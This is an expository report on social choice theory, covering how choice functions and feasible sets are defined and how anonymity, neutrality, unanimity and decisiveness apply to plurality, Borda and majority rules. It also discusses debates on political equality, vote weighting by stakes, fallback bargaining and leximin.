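# Neutrality, unanimity, decisiveness and egalitarianism as conditions on collective choice functions

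## Choice functions, feasible sets and preference profiles

Social choice theory studies how a group can reach a decision when its members want different things. For example, the members of a committee filling a post may rank the candidates differently, so they need a procedure that turns their rankings into a result. The Frenchmen Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet pioneered the mathematical study of such procedures in the 1780s, and each defended his own voting method. Around 1950, the American economist Kenneth Arrow instead set out conditions that a reasonable procedure should meet and asked which procedures, if any, meet them.

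Four conditions recur in later work. The procedure should treat the voters alike, treat the alternatives alike, follow the voters wherever they all agree, and select a single alternative. Each condition is weak on its own, but whether one procedure can satisfy all four depends on the numbers of voters and alternatives. To state the question exactly, we must first define a procedure.

### What a choice function is

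The voters are numbered 1 to n, and X is the finite set of all m alternatives. Each voter submits a strict ranking of X, which orders the alternatives from best to worst with no ties. The ranking with a first, b second and c last is written abc. Three alternatives have six strict rankings, or thirteen rankings if ties are allowed. The profile d = (d₁, …, dₙ) is the list of all the voters' rankings.

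The alternatives available on a given occasion make up the feasible set A, a non-empty subset of X. A choice function F assigns to every feasible set A and every profile d a choice set F(A, d), a non-empty subset of A. This definition follows *Voting Procedures* (Brams and Fishburn, 2002), a survey that also covers elections with several seats, where F must return at least as many candidates as there are seats, but here there is always one seat.

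F must return at least one alternative, but it may return more. A choice set with two or more members is a tie, and it may include every feasible alternative. Brams and Fishburn concede that unresolved ties can be a nuisance in practice, but they allow them to keep tie-breaking devices, which bring difficulties of their own, out of the definition. They also distinguish a voter's ballot from the voter's true preferences, since people sometimes vote strategically. The two coincide when everyone votes sincerely.

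Mathematically, F is only a table of inputs and outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* therefore treats majority rule among two people and majority rule among three as different functions, even though the instructions sound alike. It also counts 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules for two alternatives and three voters, since there are 2³ = 8 profiles and each has three possible outcomes (one alternative, the other, or a tie). Seven voters ranking three alternatives can produce 6⁷ = 279,936 profiles, each with seven possible choice sets, so the number of rules for the full set X alone is 7 to the power 279,936, which has more than 236,000 digits. Nearly all of these rules are absurd, and conditions such as the four above exclude absurd rules many at a time.

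### Seven voters and five rules

Suppose seven voters rank three alternatives as follows.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | a b c |
| 2 | b c a |
| 2 | c b a |

The plurality rule chooses the feasible alternative ranked first on the most ballots. Here a is ranked first on three ballots and b and c on two each, so plurality chooses a.

With three feasible alternatives, Borda's rule gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, and chooses the alternative with the highest total. Alternative a gets 3 × 2 = 6 points. Alternative b gets 3 from the first group, 4 from the second and 2 from the third, for a total of 9. Alternative c gets 2 + 4 = 6, so Borda's rule chooses b.

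Pairwise majority compares the alternatives two at a time and chooses the Condorcet winner, the alternative that a majority prefers to each of the others. Four of the seven voters prefer b to a, and five prefer b to c, so b wins again.

The disagreement arises because plurality counts only first places, so its result does not reflect that four of the seven voters put a last and nobody puts b last. Alternative a also loses its pairwise contest with c.

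Pairwise majority does not always produce a winner, however. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Social choice* gives this Condorcet cycle as the simplest profile without a Condorcet winner. Condorcet knew of the problem, though according to Brams and Fishburn he was unclear about what to do next. To be a choice function, pairwise majority needs a further clause for such profiles, and the crudest one is to choose everything in A. Plurality and Borda's rule need no such clause, but both return a three-way tie on this profile because each alternative has one first place and three Borda points.

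Two more rules are useful as test cases because they fail in different ways, though neither is a serious proposal. Under the dictatorship of voter i, F(A, d) contains only the feasible alternative that i ranks highest, whatever the other voters prefer. Under the constant rule, F(A, d) = A whatever the ballots. Dictatorship always selects a single alternative, has no bias towards any alternative, and never goes against a unanimous electorate, since the dictator is part of it. It violates only equality among voters. The constant rule treats all voters equally and all alternatives equally, because it never rules out any feasible alternative.

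### The same ballots with fewer options

Many authors do not include the feasible set A as an argument of the choice function. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, fixes one set of alternatives and lets the rule depend only on the profile. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) notes that the literature uses "social choice function" both for a map from a profile to one winner and for a rule for choosing from every set of available candidates. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) makes the feasible set a separate argument, as this report does.

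F needs the feasible set A as a separate argument because options can disappear after people have voted. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow imagined an election in which one of the candidates dies after every voter has filed a full ranking. He thought the dead candidate's name should be deleted from each list and the procedure applied to what remains. He offered the case in support of a condition on what may happen when voters' rankings change while the available options stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the example therefore seems not to fit the condition, since a candidate becomes unavailable but nobody's preferences change. It does illustrate why F needs two arguments, because d stays fixed while A shrinks.

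If c withdraws from the seven-voter election, three ballots read ab and four read ba. Plurality, which chose a from the full field, now chooses b by four votes to three, although no voter's preferences have changed. If b withdraws instead, plurality chooses c over a, also by four to three, so a loses both of its two-way races despite winning the three-way race. If a withdraws, plurality chooses b over c by five to two.

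Borda's rule takes lower places into account and can still do worse than plurality, so plurality's neglect of them is not to blame. Brams and Fishburn give an example with thirteen voters and four candidates. Four voters have the ranking axbc, three have caxb and six have bcax. The Borda totals are 24 for a, 22 for b, 21 for c and 11 for x, so a wins. Every voter prefers a to x, and it seems that x's presence should not matter. But if x is removed and the ballots are recounted with 2, 1 and 0 points, the totals become 11 for a, 16 for b and 12 for c, which puts a last. Brams and Fishburn remark that one might suspect a's supporters of having nominated x to make a win.

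Instead of counting again, one could keep the original totals and choose the highest scorer still available, in which case alternative a would still win. This is a different choice function. The two agree on every profile when all of X is feasible and differ only when some alternative is unavailable, so they would be indistinguishable under a definition without A. In what follows, plurality and Borda's rule always recount on the shortened ballots.

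Keeping the original totals amounts to ranking all the alternatives once and for all, which is how Arrow set up the problem. His social welfare function is a rule that takes a profile and returns a full social ranking of X, possibly with ties. The group then chooses whatever ranks highest in any given feasible set. Arrow took this to be rational behaviour for a community, by analogy with a consumer who has fixed tastes and faces changing prices.

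Every social welfare function yields a choice function in this way. The converse fails, as the seven-voter example shows. Plurality chooses a alone from the set of all three alternatives, so a social ranking that produced its choices would have to place a above b. But plurality chooses b from the pair of a and b, which would require the same ranking to place b above a. A choice function is thus the less demanding notion, because it specifies the winners for each feasible set without requiring that choices from different sets be consistent.

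Kenneth May wrote in 1952 that the whole pattern of group choice could be built up from the group's preferences between pairs, so that the case of two alternatives was really the only one. Arrow replied, as Hansen (2009) recounts in *Kenneth O. May*, that this holds only if the group's preferences are also assumed to be transitive (if the group prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z). Otherwise nothing connects the choices from pairs with the choices from larger sets. Arrow was right, because plurality and Borda's rule both reduce to a majority vote when there are two alternatives, and so agree on every pair in every profile, yet they choose differently from a, b and c in the example above.

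### Exchanging ballots and renaming alternatives

Stating precisely that a rule treats voters alike, or alternatives alike, requires the idea of a permutation, a one-to-one mapping of a set onto itself. A permutation p of the voters reassigns the same ballots among them, changing the profile (d₁, …, dₙ) to (d_p(1), …, d_p(n)). If voters 1 and 4 in the seven-voter example swap their ballots, abc and bca, there are still three abc ballots and two of each other kind. Plurality, Borda's rule and pairwise majority therefore choose as before, but the choice under the dictatorship of voter 1 changes from a to b.

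A rule that no such exchange can affect may depend only on how many ballots of each kind there are. It can still depend on more than how many voters prefer x to y for each pair x and y, so Grossi's claim that nothing else matters for such a rule is too strong. Suppose two voters submit abc and cba in one case, and bac and cab in another. In both cases the voters split one to one on every pair. But plurality, which does not depend on who cast which ballot, returns a tie between a and c in the first case and between b and c in the second.

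A permutation of the alternatives renames them on every ballot but does not move ballots between voters. If a and c are swapped throughout the seven-voter profile, it contains three ballots cba, two bac and two abc. Plurality chose a before the swap and now chooses c. Borda's rule and pairwise majority still choose b, whose name has not changed. Under all three rules, the choice set is renamed in the same way as the ballots.

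Renaming the alternatives in the Condorcet cycle, with b for a, c for b and a for c, turns the ballot abc into bca, bca into cab, and cab into abc. The group still has the same three ballots, but each now belongs to a different voter. A renaming that leaves the number of ballots of each kind unchanged is a symmetry of the profile. The seven-voter profile has only the trivial symmetry, which renames nothing, because only one ranking appears three times and any symmetry must leave that ranking unchanged. The four conditions conflict on the profiles that have other symmetries.

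### The four conditions and their names

With these definitions, each condition takes a sentence.

- Anonymity: exchanging the voters' ballots among them never changes the choice set.
- Neutrality: renaming the alternatives in the feasible set and in every ballot renames the choice set in the same way.
- Unanimity: if every voter ranks x first among the feasible alternatives, F chooses only x.
- Decisiveness: the choice set always has exactly one member.

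These conditions entered the literature at different times. Arrow's 1950 article and his book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) contain neither anonymity, the equal treatment of voters, nor neutrality, the equal treatment of alternatives. Instead of equality among voters, Arrow required only that nobody be a dictator. In the article, respect for unanimous preferences followed from his other conditions. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May 1952) made anonymity and neutrality explicit requirements and proved that, for two alternatives, only majority rule satisfies them together with two other conditions. *The Theory of Social Choice* (Fishburn 1973) put choice functions at the centre of the subject.

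Partly because of this history, the vocabulary is inconsistent. May's word for anonymity was "egalitarian". Grossi and *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) use "resolute" for what Fishburn called "decisive", while Dasgupta and Maskin, in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, write of "generic" decisiveness.

| Name used here | Other names | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | egalitarian, symmetric | "Egalitarian" can also mean equality of outcomes |
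| Neutrality | duality (for two alternatives) | None of these names refers to a neutral voter or chairperson |
| Unanimity | Pareto, dominance, efficiency | These other names usually mean a stronger condition, which excludes y whenever every voter prefers some feasible x to it |
| Decisiveness | resolute, resolvable, single-valued | May's "decisive" permits ties |

The last entry causes the most confusion because "decisive" has two meanings. In May's framework, the group's decision between x and y is 1 for x, −1 for y or 0 for indifference. As Hansen reports the condition, a rule is "decisive" if it returns exactly one of these values for every profile. Even a tied vote returns a single value, 0, so majority rule meets this condition. In this report's terms, a tied vote produces a choice set with two members, so majority rule with an even number of voters is not decisive.

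## Egalitarianism: equal treatment of voters and equal outcomes for voters

When May called a voting rule egalitarian, he meant only that it treats all voters alike. In ordinary speech, an egalitarian also cares about how people fare, especially the worst-off. A rule can meet either of these demands while failing the other.

### Anonymity

A choice function F is anonymous if

F(A, (d₁, …, dₙ)) = F(A, (d_p(1), …, d_p(n)))

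for every feasible set A, every profile d and every permutation p of the voters. To test a rule, it is enough to swap ballots two at a time, since a series of such swaps can produce any permutation. Since only the number of ballots of each kind matters, the 279,936 profiles for seven voters and three alternatives collapse into 792 tallies.

May wrote that his condition "might well be termed anonymity" and that equality was the more usual label. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2020), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, quote this remark and ask whether anonymity and equality are the same. They point out that people often design a rule before they know who will vote, so the rule refers to roles such as "chair" or "member 7", which the group assigns later. They prove that a rule is anonymous exactly when the same people with the same preferences get the same result however the roles are assigned.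 Bartholdi and colleagues think this condition is too strong, and defend a weaker one that requires only that all voters have equivalent roles.

Anonymity is much stronger than Arrow's requirement that nobody be a dictator. Suppose three members of a club of a hundred decide everything by majority vote among themselves and ignore the other 97 ballots. Nobody is a dictator, since any of the three can lose to the other two, but swapping an insider's ballot with an outsider's can change the result. In a milder example from Hansen, majority rule counts voter 1's ballot twice. That rule meets all of May's conditions except equality among voters.

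Anonymity is also easily confused with the secret ballot. A rule is anonymous if the result does not depend on who cast which ballot, whether or not people can find out how anyone voted. A parliament that calls out each member's name and records the answer can still use an anonymous rule. Conversely, a company could hold a secret ballot with unsigned papers worth one, ten or a hundred votes according to each shareholder's holding. That rule would not be anonymous, because the result would depend on which shareholders cast which ballots.

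### Casting votes, weights and rules that ignore everyone

Whether a rule is anonymous depends on the function from ballots to outcomes, and the wording of the regulations can make an anonymous rule look non-anonymous or the reverse. Suppose a committee of four, including its chair, chooses between x and y by majority, and the chair has an extra casting vote in a tie. If the chair and one colleague vote for x and the other two vote for y, x wins. If the chair then swaps ballots with an opponent, y wins, so the rule is not anonymous. But in a committee of five where everyone must vote for x or y, ties cannot occur, so the casting vote is never used and the rule is the same as majority rule, which is anonymous.

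Some committees let the chair vote only when the other members tie. With four other members, this is also equivalent to majority rule among all five, so the chair has no special privilege. If the others split two to two, the chair's vote creates a majority, and if they split three to one, the chair's vote could not have changed the result. With three other members, a tie is impossible, so the chair never votes.

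The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists weighted majority rules with unequal weights among the rules that violate anonymity, which is usually right but not always. If three voters have weights of 49, 49 and 2, any two of them outweigh the third, so the result is the same as if each had one vote. By contrast, Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, describe a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each. When there are two options, at least two of those three always agree, and their four votes beat the remaining three, so the voter with one vote never affects the result.

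The constant rule, which always returns every feasible alternative, makes it harder to equate anonymity with political equality. It is anonymous because ballots have no effect on the outcome, so exchanging them changes nothing. A rule that always chose the alternative with the most last places would also be anonymous. Anonymity guarantees that voters have equal influence, but that influence can be zero, as under the first rule, or perverse, as under the second.

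Bengtson and Nielsen's *Having enough of a say* uses a similar observation against political equality itself. Giving everyone one vote is better than giving nobody a vote, yet people are equal in both cases. The paper concludes that what matters is whether each person has enough of a say. A defender of equality can accept the observation but reject the conclusion. Adding unanimity to anonymity excludes the constant rule without allowing anyone a second vote. If having enough of a say were all that mattered, there would be no objection to a rule that gave everyone enough and a favoured few more.

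### Whether anonymity amounts to political equality

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has developed one of the fullest arguments for equal votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* sets out its three premises: people's interests deserve equal advancement; people are fallible and biased judges of those interests, including their own; and everyone has a fundamental interest in being able to see that others treat them as an equal. Because people who share a society disagree about what justice requires, no policy will look like equal treatment to all of them. An equal say in choosing the policy can look like equal treatment to everyone, because each person can verify it without first settling the disagreement. Christiano calls this ideal of visibly equal treatment "public equality".

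Christiano (2015) argues in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* that people who know more should not get more votes, because any standard for identifying the competent would itself be partisan. Citizens who received fewer votes under a standard they had reason to reject would have reason to think that their interests counted for less. This argument allows that some people are wiser than others, but assumes that there is no public test of wisdom.

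Anonymity is the natural way to formalize an equal say at the moment of voting. Dasgupta and Maskin say it captures "voting equality", one of the political scientist Robert Dahl's criteria for democratic decisions. It leaves out much that democratic theorists care about, such as who sets the agenda and who gets a hearing before the vote, but a condition on F could hardly cover those. In an essay on political equality, Christiano notes that the criteria of procedural equality leave some outcomes undetermined, so a group that wants a determinate result must either break one of the criteria or bring in resources other than votes. For example, if one voter prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, treating them equally doesn't determine which alternative to choose.

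#### Permanent minorities

The political theorist Eddie Hyland raises a different objection in *Majority rule*. He imagines a community of Reds and Blues in which all the Reds agree on every issue and all the Blues take the opposite side. If there are 61 Reds and 40 Blues, the Blues lose every vote. They can vote, and their votes count equally, but some theorists consider them effectively disenfranchised.

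The usual consolation for losing a vote is the prospect of winning a later one, but Hyland shows how much this depends on voters' choices being independent. If each of the 101 voters decided every issue by an independent coin toss, each would be on the winning side about 54 per cent of the time. In the divided community, Reds win every vote and Blues win none, however many votes are held.

Brian Barry, another political theorist, replied that the objection misunderstands power, which is the potential to affect an outcome. On his view, each Blue has the same potential as each Red, but there are more Reds and they vote the other way. Abizadeh rejects this view in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, arguing that it leaves out the power of numbers and, with it, the inequality that members of persistent minorities face.

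Hyland draws on Jack Lively's book *Democracy* (1975), which distinguishes prospective equality, meaning that nobody starts with an institutional disadvantage, from retrospective equality, meaning that everyone's vote contributed equally to the actual result. A fair lottery that picks one voter to decide the matter provides prospective equality, since everyone has the same chance of being picked, but not retrospective equality, since only one vote counts. Lively argued that no institution can guarantee retrospective equality, because whenever people vote for incompatible options, the votes for the rejected options are ineffective.

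Anonymity is a form of prospective equality, and Barry is right that the Blues have it, but they may still have a complaint. Even Christiano, the leading defender of an equal say, does not think that equal votes are sufficient. He accepts that the existence of a persistent minority violates public equality, since everyone can see that the system is setting back the minority's fundamental interests, and he concludes that a society ought to arrange its institutions so that no minority is persistent.

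Still, the Blues' complaint is mainly about majority voting on one issue at a time. F describes a single occasion, so it cannot represent the fact that the Blues lose every time. Some remedies, such as a veto that only Blues can use, break anonymity. But a community can also address the complaint without breaking anonymity, by voting on packages of issues under a rule less favourable to majorities, as an example below will show.

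#### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject equal votes as a general rule and propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, where a stake is the difference the decision makes to someone's interests. Equal votes are then correct only when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is plausible in national elections. When stakes differ, an equal vote can be disrespectful, because it subjects people deeply affected by a decision to the will of people barely affected by it. They argue that equal votes also defeat Christiano's own aim of equal consideration of interests, because people with small stakes can outvote people with large ones.

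They add a theorem about weighted majority voting. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well person i's interests fare under x, and let f be an increasing concave function, so that the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. In a vote between x and y, give person i a weight of |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|. If everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted majority always favours the option with the larger sum of f(Iᵢ). The weights of those voting for x add up to the gains in f from choosing x over y, and the weights of those voting for y add up to the losses, so x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses.

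The Condorcet cycle illustrates the theorem. Suppose the three voters have the following interests, and f leaves the numbers unchanged, which is the limiting case where the badly off get no extra priority.

| Ballot | Interests under a | Interests under b | Interests under c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a b c | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| b c a | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| c a b | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 11 | 12 | 5 |

Equal votes produce a cycle here, so there is no Condorcet winner. Weighting each vote by the voter's stake in that pair removes the cycle, since b then beats a by 3 to 2, b beats c by 10 to 3, and a beats c by 10 to 4. The resulting order of b, a, c matches the totals. The weights have to change from pair to pair because the first voter, for example, has a stake of 1 in the choice between a and b but 10 in the choice between a and c.

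Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even someone who knew the stakes precisely would need a vote to find the best option, because the stakes give only the size of people's interests and the vote shows which options those interests favor. They also offer proportionality as a guideline, not an exact formula, and point out that rough versions are already common. For example, towns decide town matters, and every election so far has given outsiders a weight of zero.

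Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, also want votes weighted in proportion to how much a decision affects each person, but they base this on personal autonomy. In their example, three people vote on three proposals, each of which matters immensely to a different person and hardly at all to the other two. Each person wants the proposal that matters to them and opposes the others. Equal votes defeat all three by two to one, while weighted votes pass all three, so everyone gets what they care about most.

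Angell and Huseby criticise Brighouse and Fleurbaey for measuring stakes by a theory of social justice. Part of this criticism is mistaken. They claim that two people who are equally well off would get equal weights even if the decision affected one hugely and the other barely, but the formula in the theorem does not imply this. If both people start at a level of 10, the decision reduces one to 2 and the other to 9, and f is the square root, then the weights are about 1.75 and 0.16, a ratio of roughly eleven to one.

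Their other objection, which is more serious, is that someone has to choose f, and the choice depends on a view about how much priority the worse-off deserve. Citizens disagree about this and might expect to vote on it. Christiano's reply to plural voting, which he aimed at weights for competence, applies here too, because a measure of stakes can be as partisan as a measure of wisdom. Weighting votes by stakes would require, for example, comparing a religious believer's stake in a law on Sunday trading with a shopkeeper's, whereas giving everyone an equal vote requires no such comparison.

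Another worry is that the rich, who have property and investments in many places, would get votes in all of them. Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone a fixed total of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby think this equalises votes for their own sake and overlooks why people need them. They answer the worry about the rich by arguing that a large sum of money need not mean a strong interest. For example, a billionaire's investment may matter less than a poor community's traditional site. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor ones.

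Weighted votes violate anonymity if the condition applies only to ballots, since swapping the ballots of a person with a large stake and a person with a small one can change the result. They satisfy it if the input also includes stakes, because the weighted totals stay the same when two people exchange both their ballots and their stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore do not favour anyone by name, and their dispute with Christiano is about whether a voting rule may use information beyond the ballots. Christiano has the better case on grounds of publicity when the electorate is large and divided. His argument is much weaker when the difference in stakes is obvious to everyone, as when a whole country votes on one village's footpath.

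### The voter with the worst outcome

An egalitarian about outcomes judges a decision by how well off it leaves each voter. If the only information is the voters' rankings, the closest equivalent of the worst-off person is the voter who ranks the chosen alternative lowest. Fallback bargaining, which Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour named, chooses an alternative whose lowest position in any voter's ranking is as high as possible.

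The rule works like a negotiation. Each voter at first accepts only their first choice, then their top two, then their top three, and so on until at least one alternative is acceptable to all. The rule chooses every alternative then acceptable to all. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) gives an equivalent definition, in which the rule finds for each alternative the smallest number of alternatives that any voter ranks below it, and chooses the alternatives for which this number is greatest.

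Suppose 99 voters have the ranking abc and one has cba. Alternatives a and c each have a lowest position of third, while b is second on every ballot, so fallback bargaining chooses b. Yet 99 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. Plurality, Borda's rule and pairwise majority all choose a. The Borda scores are 198 for a, 100 for b and 2 for c.

Fallback bargaining is anonymous, because an alternative's lowest position does not depend on who cast which ballot. It is neutral, because the calculation is the same for every alternative. It also satisfies the weak Pareto condition. If every voter prefers x to y, then y is ranked below x on any ballot where x has its lowest position. So y's lowest position is worse than x's, and the rule cannot choose y.

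The rule is not decisive. When there are only two alternatives, any disagreement among voters produces a tie. If c withdraws from the hundred-voter election, a and b tie even though 99 voters prefer a. Ties also occur with more alternatives. Ozkes and Sanver give a profile of six voters and five alternatives in which three alternatives are each ranked fourth at worst, so the rule returns all three.

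The same concern for the worst-placed voter can help a permanent minority. Suppose a Red majority and a Blue minority decide two issues together, and RB is the package in which the Reds get their way on the first issue and the Blues on the second. If the Reds care more about the first issue, their ranking is RR, RB, BR, BB. If the Blues care more about the second, theirs is BB, RB, BR, RR. Majority voting gives the Reds both issues, however small their majority. Fallback bargaining chooses RB, everyone's second choice, and still treats all voters and all packages equally.

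To many people, however, the result in the hundred-voter case seems plainly mistaken, because one dissenter overrides 99 voters. Whether it is mistaken depends on how well off each alternative would leave each voter. The ballots do not record this, and an alternative's position in a voter's ranking is a poor measure of it. Alternative a might be a catastrophe for the dissenter and b a trivial inconvenience for everyone else, or the dissenter might hardly mind while the other 99 mind a great deal.

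### Welfare levels, maximin and leximin

If we know how well off each person would be under each alternative, and can compare one person's welfare under x with another's under y, we can rank alternatives by the welfare of whoever is worst off under each. This rule is called maximin. Economists often use it as the formal version of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged.

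Maximin fails the strong Pareto condition, which ranks one outcome above another if some people are better off and nobody is worse off. Suppose x gives three people the levels (2, 5, 9) and z gives them (2, 6, 9). The second person is better off under z and nobody is worse off, but maximin ranks the two as equal because the lowest level is 2 in both. Maximin does satisfy the weak Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone is better off, because the lowest level must then rise.

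Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", fixes this. It compares the worst-off person under each alternative, then the second worst-off if those are equal, then the third, and so on. In the example, the worst-off people are tied at 2, so leximin compares 5 with 6 and ranks z above x. Leximin can also compare positions in rankings. In Ozkes and Sanver's six-voter profile, it removes one of the three tied alternatives because that alternative has the same second-lowest position as the others but a worse third-lowest.

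In *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1976), the economist Peter Hammond explained what commits someone to leximin with a condition about conflicts between two people. Suppose person i is better off under x, person j is better off under y, i is worse off than j under both alternatives, and everyone else is as well off under x as under y. In symbols, the welfare levels of i and j satisfy uᵢ(y) < uᵢ(x) < uⱼ(x) < uⱼ(y), where uᵢ(x) is person i's welfare under x. Hammond equity then requires x to rank at least as high as y.

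Some rules turn any possible set of welfare levels into a complete and transitive ranking of the alternatives, with ties allowed. Leximin is the only such rule that satisfies all of the following conditions.

- Independence: the ranking of x and y depends only on people's welfare levels under x and y.
- Anonymity: exchanging people's welfare levels among them, for all alternatives at once, leaves the ranking unchanged.
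- Strong Pareto: x ranks above y if somebody is better off under x and nobody is worse off, and the two rank equally if everybody is equally well off under both.
- Hammond equity.

Maximin satisfies all of these conditions except strong Pareto, and ranking alternatives by total welfare satisfies all except Hammond equity. Both rules are anonymous, so treating people alike does not determine how much priority the worst-off should have.

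Hammond equity concerns only two people at a time, but applying it repeatedly can justify large losses for many people to give one person a small gain. Suppose three people have the levels (1, 100, 100). Hammond equity implies that (2, 10, 100) is at least as good, since the first person gains and the second, who is better off throughout, loses. It also implies that (3, 10, 10) is at least as good as (2, 10, 100). Strong Pareto then implies that (4, 11, 11) is better than (3, 10, 10). So a gain of 3 for one person outweighs a loss of 89 for each of two others. The same argument works for a million others, with more steps. Anyone who finds this intolerable has to reject one of the conditions, and Hammond equity is the obvious candidate because it ignores the size of the gains and losses.

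Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers also derived leximin in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), keeping independence, anonymity and strong Pareto but replacing Hammond equity with three other conditions. First, the ranking may depend on who is better off than whom, but not on by how much. Second, people whose welfare is the same under every alternative have no influence on the ranking. Third, in at least one conflict of Hammond's kind, the better-off person must not prevail. This third condition serves only to exclude leximin's mirror image, which gives priority to the best-off.

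Much of leximin's severity in d'Aspremont and Gevers's theorem comes from limiting the information a rule may use. Total welfare favours (1, 9) over (4, 5), by 10 to 9. If we replace every welfare level with its square root, the order of the levels stays the same, but the totals become 4 and about 4.24, so (4, 5) now has the higher total. A rule that may use only comparisons of levels therefore cannot depend on such totals. Someone who thinks the sizes of gains and losses are meaningful, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey must if they are to measure stakes, can reject the first of the theorem's new conditions and need not accept leximin.

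Rankings contain even less information. In the hundred-voter election, suppose the 99 would be at levels 10, 1 and 0 under a, b and c, and the dissenter at 8, 9 and 10. The lowest level is 8 under a, 1 under b and 0 under c, so maximin and leximin choose a. Now suppose the 99 would be at 10, 9 and 0, and the dissenter at 0, 9 and 10. The lowest level is then 9 under b and 0 under a and c, so both rules choose b. The ballots are identical in the two cases, so a choice function that receives only ballots must choose the same alternative in both.

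## Neutrality: equal treatment of alternatives

Neutrality requires a rule to treat all alternatives equally, just as anonymity requires it to treat all voters equally. Under a neutral rule, an alternative can win because of where voters rank it, but not because of what it is, how long it has been in force or when it comes up for a vote.

### Renaming within and between feasible sets

Let s be a permutation of X, which gives each alternative a new name. Write sA for the feasible set under the new names and sd for the profile under the new names, so that a voter ranks s(x) above s(y) in sd exactly when that voter ranks x above y in d. A choice function F is neutral if

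F(sA, sd) = sF(A, d)

for every feasible set A, every profile d and every permutation s. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2019), in *Positively responsive collective choice rules and majority rule*, define neutrality in an equivalent way.

If s only exchanges names among the members of A, then sA = A and the condition compares choices from one feasible set. But s can also turn A into a different set, and the condition then restricts how the choices from the two sets may differ. Suppose a rule uses simple majority for the pair a and b. For a and c it requires two-thirds, and returns a tie if neither gets that many votes. The rule treats the two alternatives within each pair equally. In the seven-voter profile (three ballots abc, two bca and two cba), four voters prefer b to a, so the rule chooses b from {a, b}. If b and c swap names, the ballots become three acb, two cba and two bca, and four voters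 prefer c to a. Neutrality then requires the rule to choose c from {a, c}. But c needs five votes to reach two-thirds, so the rule returns a tie and violates neutrality.

Dasgupta and Maskin consider only renamings within a single feasible set, so this rule satisfies their version of neutrality. The version with sA is better, because unequal thresholds for b and c clearly favor one alternative over the other. Even this version does not require a rule to treat feasible sets of different sizes consistently, since renaming never changes the number of alternatives. A rule that uses plurality for three alternatives and Borda's rule for four is therefore neutral.

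### Duality

With only two alternatives, x and y, the only renaming that changes anything is the swap, which reverses every vote. Neutrality then means that reversing every vote reverses the result. If Dᵢ is voter i's preference and f is the group's decision, both on May's scale of 1 for x, −1 for y and 0 for indifference, the condition as Hansen states it is

f(−D₁, …, −Dₙ) = −f(D₁, …, Dₙ).

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls this condition duality. Neutrality excludes most rules. With three voters, the eight strict profiles form four pairs of opposites. The outcome on one profile in a pair determines the outcome on the other, so only 3⁴ = 81 of the 6,561 possible rules are neutral. One of the 81 always chooses the alternative with fewer votes, so neutrality does not guarantee that a vote for an alternative helps it.

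When every voter is indifferent, reversing their preferences changes nothing, so a neutral rule must return a tie. A rule that keeps the status quo in this case is therefore slightly biased towards it.

### A stronger condition with the same name

The economist Amartya Sen used "neutrality" for a stronger condition. If each voter ranks x and y in one profile the same way as that voter ranks z and w in another, then the group must also rank x and y in the first profile as it ranks z and w in the second. Gammie states this condition in *Theory May* as part of a computer-checked proof of Sen's extension of May's theorem. "Pairwise neutrality" is a clearer name for it.

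Pairwise neutrality implies Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's preference between x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y. To see this, let z = x and w = y. If every voter ranks x and y the same way in both profiles, the group must also rank them the same way in both, regardless of how the voters rank the other alternatives.

Neutrality and independence together also imply pairwise neutrality. Suppose the voters rank x and y in d as they rank z and w in d′. If we rename x as z and y as w throughout d, neutrality implies that the choice from z and w in the renamed profile matches the choice from x and y in d. Each voter ranks z and w the same way in the renamed profile and in d′, so independence implies that the two profiles yield the same choice from that pair.

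The version of Borda's rule that keeps the original total scores when some alternatives are unavailable illustrates the difference. If only a and c are feasible, moving b on the ballots can still change the result.

| Ballots | Score of a | Score of c | Choice from {a, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 abc, 2 bca, 2 cba | 6 | 6 | a and c |
| 3 acb, 2 bca, 2 cba | 6 | 9 | c |
| 3 abc, 4 bca | 6 | 4 | a |

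In all three profiles the same three voters prefer a to c and the same four prefer c to a, so the rule violates pairwise neutrality. It is still neutral, because if the alternatives are renamed, each keeps its score under its new name. The rule uses the voters' opinions of an alternative that is not available, but it has no bias towards a or c.

Horan and colleagues require from the start that the choice depend only on preferences among available alternatives. They concede that a strong dislike of some unavailable alternative might reveal something relevant about a voter, but they think such cases would also cast doubt on neutrality.

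Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, gives a practical reason to want the stronger condition. Independence lets a planner settle each pair by looking only at the votes on that pair, but the planner may need a different procedure for every pair. With ten alternatives, that could mean 45 procedures. Under pairwise neutrality, the planner can use one procedure for all 45 pairs.

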